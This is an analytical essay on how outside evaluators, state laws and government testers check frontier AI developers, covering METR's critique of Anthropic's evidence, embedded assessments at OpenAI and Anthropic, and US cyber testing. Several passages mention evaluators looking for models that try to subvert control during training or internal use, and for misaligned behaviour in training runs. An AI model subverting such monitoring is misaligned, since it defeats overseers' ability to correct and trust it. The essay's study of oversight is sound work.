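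Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. An honest assessment of internal risk would describe where monitoring is weak, which would help a thief or a dishonest employee. California's legislators gave this danger as a reason for keeping the summaries confidential. Kwon and Casper point out that other industries share sensitive information with regulators. Nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before they test a drug on people. An evaluator who reads the records on the company's premises creates less risk of a leak than a regulator who collects copies.

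One objection is *regulatory capture*, meaning that large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the phrase to describe Amodei's plan. Suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes rules for its own industry, particularly costly ones that it could afford more easily than a new competitor. The revenue limit in the state laws partly addresses this concern by exempting small companies from most of the duties.

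Capture could also happen less visibly, through dependence on the companies' expertise. Under SB 53, developers write the frameworks, choose the tests and summarise the results. Few people outside the companies can judge this work, and some of them move to the companies or to government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the summaries, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues discloses all three moves. A regulator will probably have to recruit from the same small group, so conflict-of-interest rules, like those for auditors in Illinois, matter more here than in an industry with many independent experts.

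## Who checks the developers' tests?

Outside groups, including nonprofit evaluators, paid contractors and government institutes, check some of the developers' tests, almost always at the developer's invitation and on terms it has agreed to. No American state law gives outsiders the right to check these tests until Illinois's audits begin in 2028. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators much more access to their companies than before, but mostly to look for misaligned models, not to check the protections against misuse.

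### What an evaluator needs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements for evaluators. They should know how tests of frontier models can go wrong, own no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. But even a skilled, independent evaluator can reach a poor finding if the developer doesn't provide enough access to the model, enough time, the necessary records or the freedom to publish.

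Outside evaluators, like the developer's own testers, need a version of the model without safeguards, especially since some safeguards are invisible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic planned to secretly degrade Fable 5's answers for people using it to develop frontier AI, but then said it was changing course. Under the original plan, a researcher testing the model's AI research skills through an ordinary account could have unknowingly measured the degraded version.

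Giving testers too little time can make a model look weaker or safer than it is. In 2025, METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than it had for an earlier model, and it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Suppose each hour of testing has a 1% chance of revealing a particular problem. Testers would then have a 33% chance of finding it in 40 hours (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) and a 98% chance in 400 hours.

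Internal records matter because many risks depend on how a company uses and controls a model. An evaluator who has only the finished model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every team that uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Staff can also point out problems missing from these records.

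When a developer can block reviews, the published reviews can together mislead readers even if each one is honest. If an evaluator writes ten reviews, three of them critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones, readers see one critical review out of eight. Redactions do less damage than a veto if the evaluator can disclose them and say whether the conclusions depend on the missing material.

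Each kind of access also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outside testers can reduce this risk by working in the company's offices on its equipment, but this gives the company even more control over the conditions of their work.

### Where METR found Anthropic's evidence weak

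Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with that conclusion but finds that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it.

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of whether it could work on its own, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Staff who put the chance at 45% and staff who put it at 1% had to give the same answer, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not show that the chance was very low.

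At first, five of the 16 gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up only on the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. Anthropic could have followed up with some of the other 11 too.

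One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, counting the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review to match the expected correction, but METR (2026) asks readers to use the original.

METR also objected to the survey's wording. Staff could read in the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could bias staff towards understating the model's abilities. It recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

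Anthropic's argument considered only full automation, a flaw that a better survey would not have fixed. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thinks this is probably correct but wants evidence.

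METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and the model had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had done so. Those months of use are reasonable evidence about a released model, but a developer doesn't have such evidence when deciding whether to release one, and never has it for a model that only its staff use.

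The review also came too late to cover Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview. METR started on 6 March and published on 8 May, but Anthropic's staff had been using this much more capable model since February. METR didn't review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons either, so its agreement does not independently support Anthropic's conclusions about misuse.

Anthropic had the power to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions only.

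### METR's staff inside Anthropic

By October, Anthropic had given up the veto. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's September pledge to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

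METR publishes its own assessments, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

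METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large result of METR's deeper access, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it described in October.

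Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a legitimate safety reason, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Other experts would be most useful when the evidence is this ambiguous, but they can't see it. METR did publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

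Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which helped run the study of novices working on biology problems, and the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will red-team Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly.

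Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is hard to see how a firm with that much business tied to Anthropic could meet Anthropic's own standard of independence. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government but that neither exists yet.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations. They are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings.

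| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access | Its own assessments, with redactions but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control during training, tests or internal use | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions |
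| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, with redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one used only internally | One report on released models only, with redactions |
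| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Interpretability researchers working with OpenAI's | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

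Apollo's position at OpenAI differs most clearly from METR's at Anthropic in the rules on conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

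NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

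A narrow scope can be justified, because six people may learn more from spending four months on one well-defined question than from a broad look at a company with thousands of staff. The restriction on conversations is harder to defend, because an employee who wants to report a problem may not want the company to know about it first. The restriction also makes it harder for evaluators to find out that they are asking the wrong question.

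Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. The distinction matters if a company later cites how many outside evaluators it has as evidence of oversight, because an adviser who helps to fix a training run is partly judging their own work when they assess the result.

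### Which evaluators see internal use?

METR's arrangement at Anthropic covers internal use most broadly, since METR's staff can look at the company's practices as well as its models. Apollo's work at OpenAI specifically checks whether models have tried to subvert control while staff were using them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can also publicly explain the limits on its work. METR's first project at OpenAI concerns training, although the two have tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce may examine an internal-only model but can't publish anything about it, so OpenAI's board committee would learn of any bad behavior without the public finding out.

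In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a release. This schedule suits internal use much better, because a company that never released its best model would still have to show it to METR while taking part.

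None of these projects is mainly about people inside the company misusing a model. METR could look into this at Anthropic, but the projects at OpenAI concern the models' own behavior rather than employees' requests. An outside check on the coverage of Anthropic's classifiers might have found the eleven-month gap on its contractors' platforms much sooner. It would have been fairly simple, because an evaluator could have sent harmless test messages from each kind of account and seen whether the classifiers responded.

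### Government testers

AISI also depends on the developers' cooperation. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, which raised fears in the UK that only Washington would review frontier models. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests at the time, but it could still have tested other abilities. Two governments testing the same model can also catch each other's mistakes.

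CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department. Both institutes can test a model without permission once its weights are public, but they need an invitation to examine the strongest closed models.

In June 2026 the US government set up a separate process for assessing AI models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the executive order behind it, national security agencies build a classified benchmark and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before the developers release them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

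*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the voluntary framework on time. The government has not published it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported in November that officials were still refusing to give details.

Thirty days is long enough for automated tests, closer manual testing and some expert red-teaming, but not for a large uplift study or a review like METR's. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

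The Federation mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to serve as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money. The Federation also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

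The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the whole framework. The NSA could publish who makes the decision, how a developer can challenge it and how many models it has tested without revealing the questions.

Other government actions have also made the tests look less voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how, on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer thinking of declining a test knows that the government can take its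 product off the market. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but without a published standard, they can't know in advance what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether the government treats companies equally.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Anthropic says one of them is to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

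The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor can start by checking whether a company follows its own rules, but can't yet judge whether those rules meet a common minimum.

It also matters whether a company hires an auditor or an evaluator, because an evaluator might find that a classifier blocks 99% of known attacks, while an auditor might find that nobody had switched it on for a group of users. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But a few months of alignment research would not tell the public whether the company's misuse protections were running everywhere they should be.

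### What invited evaluators can and can't do

The best argument for voluntary access is that it is fast and attracts experts. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, whereas Illinois's audits will start about a year and a half after the state passed its law. Developers and evaluators can also change terms that work badly, as they did when Anthropic dropped its veto. METR evidently didn't lose Anthropic's cooperation by criticizing the February report, because METR's access grew afterwards.

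Gyges thinks METR still can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. That may be true, but applying those rules now would exclude many of the few people able to do the work. Disclosing these ties and barring evaluators from close friends' projects would reduce the problem without losing the expertise.

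Money seems a more serious concern for Accenture than for METR. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't need any one developer's fees. But it needs developers' permission to see their models, and a pooled fund of the kind Anthropic favours would not change that. A law could guarantee access while leaving the testing to specialists from several organisations.

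EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second evaluator can repeat a test, the public has to rely less on the first evaluator's independence. The redactions in METR's November assessment prevent anyone without similar access from repeating its tests.

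METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice, and both times agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It disagreed with Anthropic about the quality of the evidence and whether the company had crossed a threshold, but these disagreements caused Anthropic only some embarrassment and no delay. A harder case would arise if an evaluator concluded, a week before a planned launch, that the model was too dangerous to release. Under the current arrangements, METR could publish that conclusion about an Anthropic model, and Anthropic could release the model anyway.
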